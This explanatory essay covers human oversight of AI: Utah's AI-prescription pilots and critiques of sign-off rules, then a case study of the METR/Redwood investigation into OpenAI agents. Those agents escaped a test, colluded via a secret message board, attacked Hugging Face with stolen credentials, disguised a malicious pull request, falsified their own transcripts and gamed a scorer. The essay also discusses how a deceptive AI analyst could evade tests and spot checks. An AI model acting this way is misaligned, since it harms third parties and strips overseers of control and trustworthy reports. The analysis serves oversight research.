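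Utah keeps physicians and companies responsible for AI prescriptions while removing the physician's review of each one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that every prescription in its pilots goes out under the licence of a human physician, the prescriber of record. For refills, the physician may approve the order "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Companies must have insurance or cover the risk themselves. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause.

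This arrangement may well protect patients better than a physician who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day, because the company has to pay for its mistakes and can improve the system. It is less comfortable for the physician. Suppose one physician's name is on 10,000 prescriptions, ten of which contain the rare error. Reviewing a 10% sample, the physician would see about one of the ten but would be the prescriber of record for all of them.

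Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example in deciding on benefits or bail, and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as overriding an algorithm only when it is wrong. Second, by appearing to provide a safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. When one of these systems causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that built it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

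This reverses the accountability argument. A signature assigns responsibility fairly only if the signer has enough time, information and authority to refuse. Anthropic's testers had the authority to refuse but blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, evidently because they weren't paying enough attention. If their approval had been the legal safeguard, they would have been responsible for a task that most people in their position fail.

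Green's objection applies to some forms of sign-off more than others. MASAI's radiologists examined each image themselves, and the trial measured the outcome. In Utah's refill pilots, physicians set the protocol, which gives them some control over the system even if they never see a particular prescription. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for the design of a system they helped set up and can stop, but harder to justify holding them responsible for one unread decision out of 10,000.

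Courts can also treat a decision as automated even when a person nominally makes it. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone, so a lender might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

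Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Utah does part of this. The state publishes its agreements, requires monthly reports and can end a pilot at any time. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that refills need a physician's authorisation and that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every refill, but promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

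Others doubt that a state should run these experiments this way. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the approach a flawed regulatory playbook. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Utah's AI office replies in general terms that its agreements do not affect federal authority.

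Utah's published criteria do not meet Green's demand for evidence about the overseers. They measure how often the AI agrees with physicians, which assumes the physicians are right, but not how often a physician reviewing the AI's recommendation would notice that it was wrong. The state could find out during the first stage by adding fictitious patients with deliberately wrong recommendations to the physicians' queue. No real patient would be at risk, and the state would learn how much protection it gives up when it moves to the next stage.

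## Case study: an investigation in which AI agents analysed AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how they did this and how far they trust the results.

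### Too much to read

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes around 50 hours to read. If all three investigators had read for 12 hours a day on all six days, they would have finished about four transcripts of a million tokens each.

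Instead, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a team of analysts. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000 in API credits. On the last visit, it let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the model could in principle process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes.

To answer a question such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, GPT-5.6 Sol first read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, sometimes sending sub-agents to read whole transcripts. It wrote a report with its conclusions and best examples. The investigators read the reports and checked some of the passages themselves.

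The analyst agents checked the other agents' conduct, and people made the final check. But those people saw mainly what several layers of analysts had selected, so they would probably never see an entry that the first layer had left out.

The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which was itself too much to read. The investigators ran twelve of these searches over the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

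### Errors in the analysis

One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour found some real examples, but many of its claims didn't hold up. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis and semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", wrote on X that the analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

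The analysts also failed to report that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which were the investigation's evidence. The first search for deception missed this, and the investigators learned of it only through follow-up work on their third visit. They then searched specifically for falsified entries and found them in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but this search missed at least one agent that they knew had done the same. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

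Sloan points out in *digital pantograph* that a model asked questions about a pile of documents answers those questions, while a person reading the documents also thinks of new questions. That matters in an investigation, where nobody knows at the start which questions to ask.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, possibly because a transcript contains the agent's own justification for much of what it did. Anthropic's auto mode avoids part of this problem by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier. The investigators couldn't do that, because the agents' reasoning was part of what they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysts' summaries were too charitable about deception and may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

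This bias affects some findings more than others. A simple text search identified most of the agents that had used the message board, so the figure of 1,200 hardly depends on an analyst's sympathies. The finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable because it depends on how the analysts judged each case, and lenient analysts would tend to reach it whether or not it was true. OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support.

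### The second review

The investigators had a second analyst review one episode that the first had described too leniently. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It submitted the change as a draft pull request and described it as temporary diagnostics, which made it look harmless. According to OpenAI, the change was never merged.

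The first analyst didn't make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, so its account was substantially misleading. A good reviewer would have pointed this out. Instead, the second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, on the grounds that the agent had received approval from "the board" and that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

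The board was the agents' own unauthorised message board, so the approval came from other agents, who had no right to give it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job. The other reason is nearly as weak, because an agent using stolen credentials had little basis to assume the owner had agreed.

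The second review therefore gave the investigators a worse account than the first. If they had averaged the two opinions, or used a third copy of the model to decide between them, they might have concluded that the episode was minor. Both analysts ran on the same model, and neither treated the agents' approval of each other as worthless.

Some of the lenient readings may have been right. In another transcript, an agent considered a method because it would be "less suspicious". An analyst argued that the agent was trying to get past an automated filter, not to deceive a person. That may be correct, but checking it would require working through the technical context. The investigators therefore couldn't correct the bias by assuming that every account was too lenient.

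### A verifier that might be lying

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, was also under investigation, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The other 95% or so ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The analysts were separate copies, so they had no conduct of their own to hide. But copies of the same model had joined other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and Wijk and colleagues feared that reading about it might make the analysts more likely to side with those agents. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats they had seen, make this more plausible. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any.

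Deception is harder to deal with than honest error, even an error that every copy of a model makes. Suppose that 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contain something serious. An analyst that honestly overlooks one serious case in five will miss two or three of them. It will also miss about a fifth of similar cases in a test set with known contents, so the investigators can measure its error rate and allow for it. A deceptive analyst that recognises the test could report every case in it, giving a measured false-accept rate of zero, and then leave out all 13 real cases.

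Deception also makes spot checks less useful. If the analyst chooses which passages to show, human checkers can confirm that those passages are accurate but won't learn what it left out. To find omissions, they have to choose transcripts themselves, but a random 20 of the 1,300 would probably include none of the 13 serious cases.

The remedies differ too. If models miss something because the transcripts are confusing, better tools or clearer instructions may help all of them. Those measures wouldn't make a deceptive analyst honest. Adding more copies of it might not help either, because they share its training and read the same material, so they might make the same choice without communicating. A model from another developer would be a better check, although it might also come to sympathise with the agents it reads about.

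The investigators don't think they were deceived, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Greenblatt wrote that they had no strong reason to expect the AI analysts to sabotage the investigation. The agents in the attack also seemed much more focused on fooling the test's automated scorer than on fooling people. This is reassuring, but the finding comes largely from the same AI analysts, so it is only weak evidence that they were honest.

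### How people checked the analysts

The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand and asked the analysts to set out their evidence clearly enough to follow. Checking was difficult because the agents wrote to each other in compressed strings of capital letters, abbreviations and terms they had invented. A passage often made no sense without a lot of surrounding context. For example, the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and only learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

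They also wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. In one anecdote, an agent seemed to agree to an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances in the test. The investigators couldn't tell from the analyst's notes whether the analyst had confirmed that the agent went ahead, and they couldn't check the transcript.

Checks worked better when an answer pointed to something specific. To test whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an analyst search for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. A person can check a match like this by looking at one place in one transcript, without trusting the analyst's general judgement.

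An earlier version of this test had shown that most of the activity was missing from the available transcripts. On the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. In a random sample of messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of these to an author. OpenAI later traced six with a more thorough search, so the analyst had missed some matches, but nine messages remained untraced. OpenAI then provided the larger set, which greatly changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened.

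The investigators could also test the times they assigned to the agents' actions. The transcripts contained only rough start and end times, so analysts helped build a program that estimated the rest from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with the program's estimate. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Most of these tests came from stretches with many known times, and where known times were sparse, an estimate could be hours off. Still, the investigators could measure the program's accuracy even though unreliable analysts had helped write it, whereas they had no similar test for whether a summary was too favourable to an agent.

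### The case for using AI anyway

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Realistically, a team without AI could have read only a few transcripts closely and would have known almost nothing about the rest. It would have had little chance of reconstructing how hundreds of agents worked together, because the evidence was scattered across more transcripts than any one person could have read.

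The investigators got somewhat better results by adjusting their prompts as they went, and they think different prompting could have partly fixed many of the problems. But they believe a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors and written much more useful reports.

METR had reached a similar view before the attack. Its May 2026 frontier risk report found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. This supports using agents to search and sort material while leaving the important judgements to people. That division was difficult in this case because the AI analysts had to make many small judgements about what mattered before a person saw anything.

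Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attack, but with a model from another developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how agents running on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, examined a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It didn't choose GLM-5.2 for its independence, and at that point it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

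As far as anyone knows, GLM-5.2 had no part in the attack, which removes one reason to distrust it. But Hugging Face gives no accuracy figures, so the comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was the better analyst. Its task was also easier in one respect, because it only had to work out what the attackers did and which credentials they took, whereas METR's analysts also had to judge what agents intended.

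The METR investigation was less independent in other ways. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the model that analysed them, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, and they say the report notes every removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

### From one case to an error rate

The failed second review shows that adding another AI reviewer can make a real investigation's account worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The investigators ran a huge number of analyses and describe only a few of the errors, and they expect there are others they never found. Neither a team of people nor another company's model analysed the same transcripts for comparison. The best AI auditors did well on METR's labelled transcripts, but they judged those one at a time, and people had already established the answers.

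The attack was also unusually hard to analyse. Most companies that use AI reviewers don't need to reconstruct a week of secret cooperation among 1,200 agents, so the analysts' performance is a poor guide to how well a model would review the shop's refund feature. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but Greenblatt thinks the problem is getting worse because agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than the help people get from better models in overseeing those agents.

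Measuring how often such analysts are wrong would again require a sample labelled by people. Reading 20 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person about six months. Labelling 200 random excerpts of 5,000 words each would take only about 67 hours. In this case, though, readers would often have lacked the context to tell what the agents were doing.
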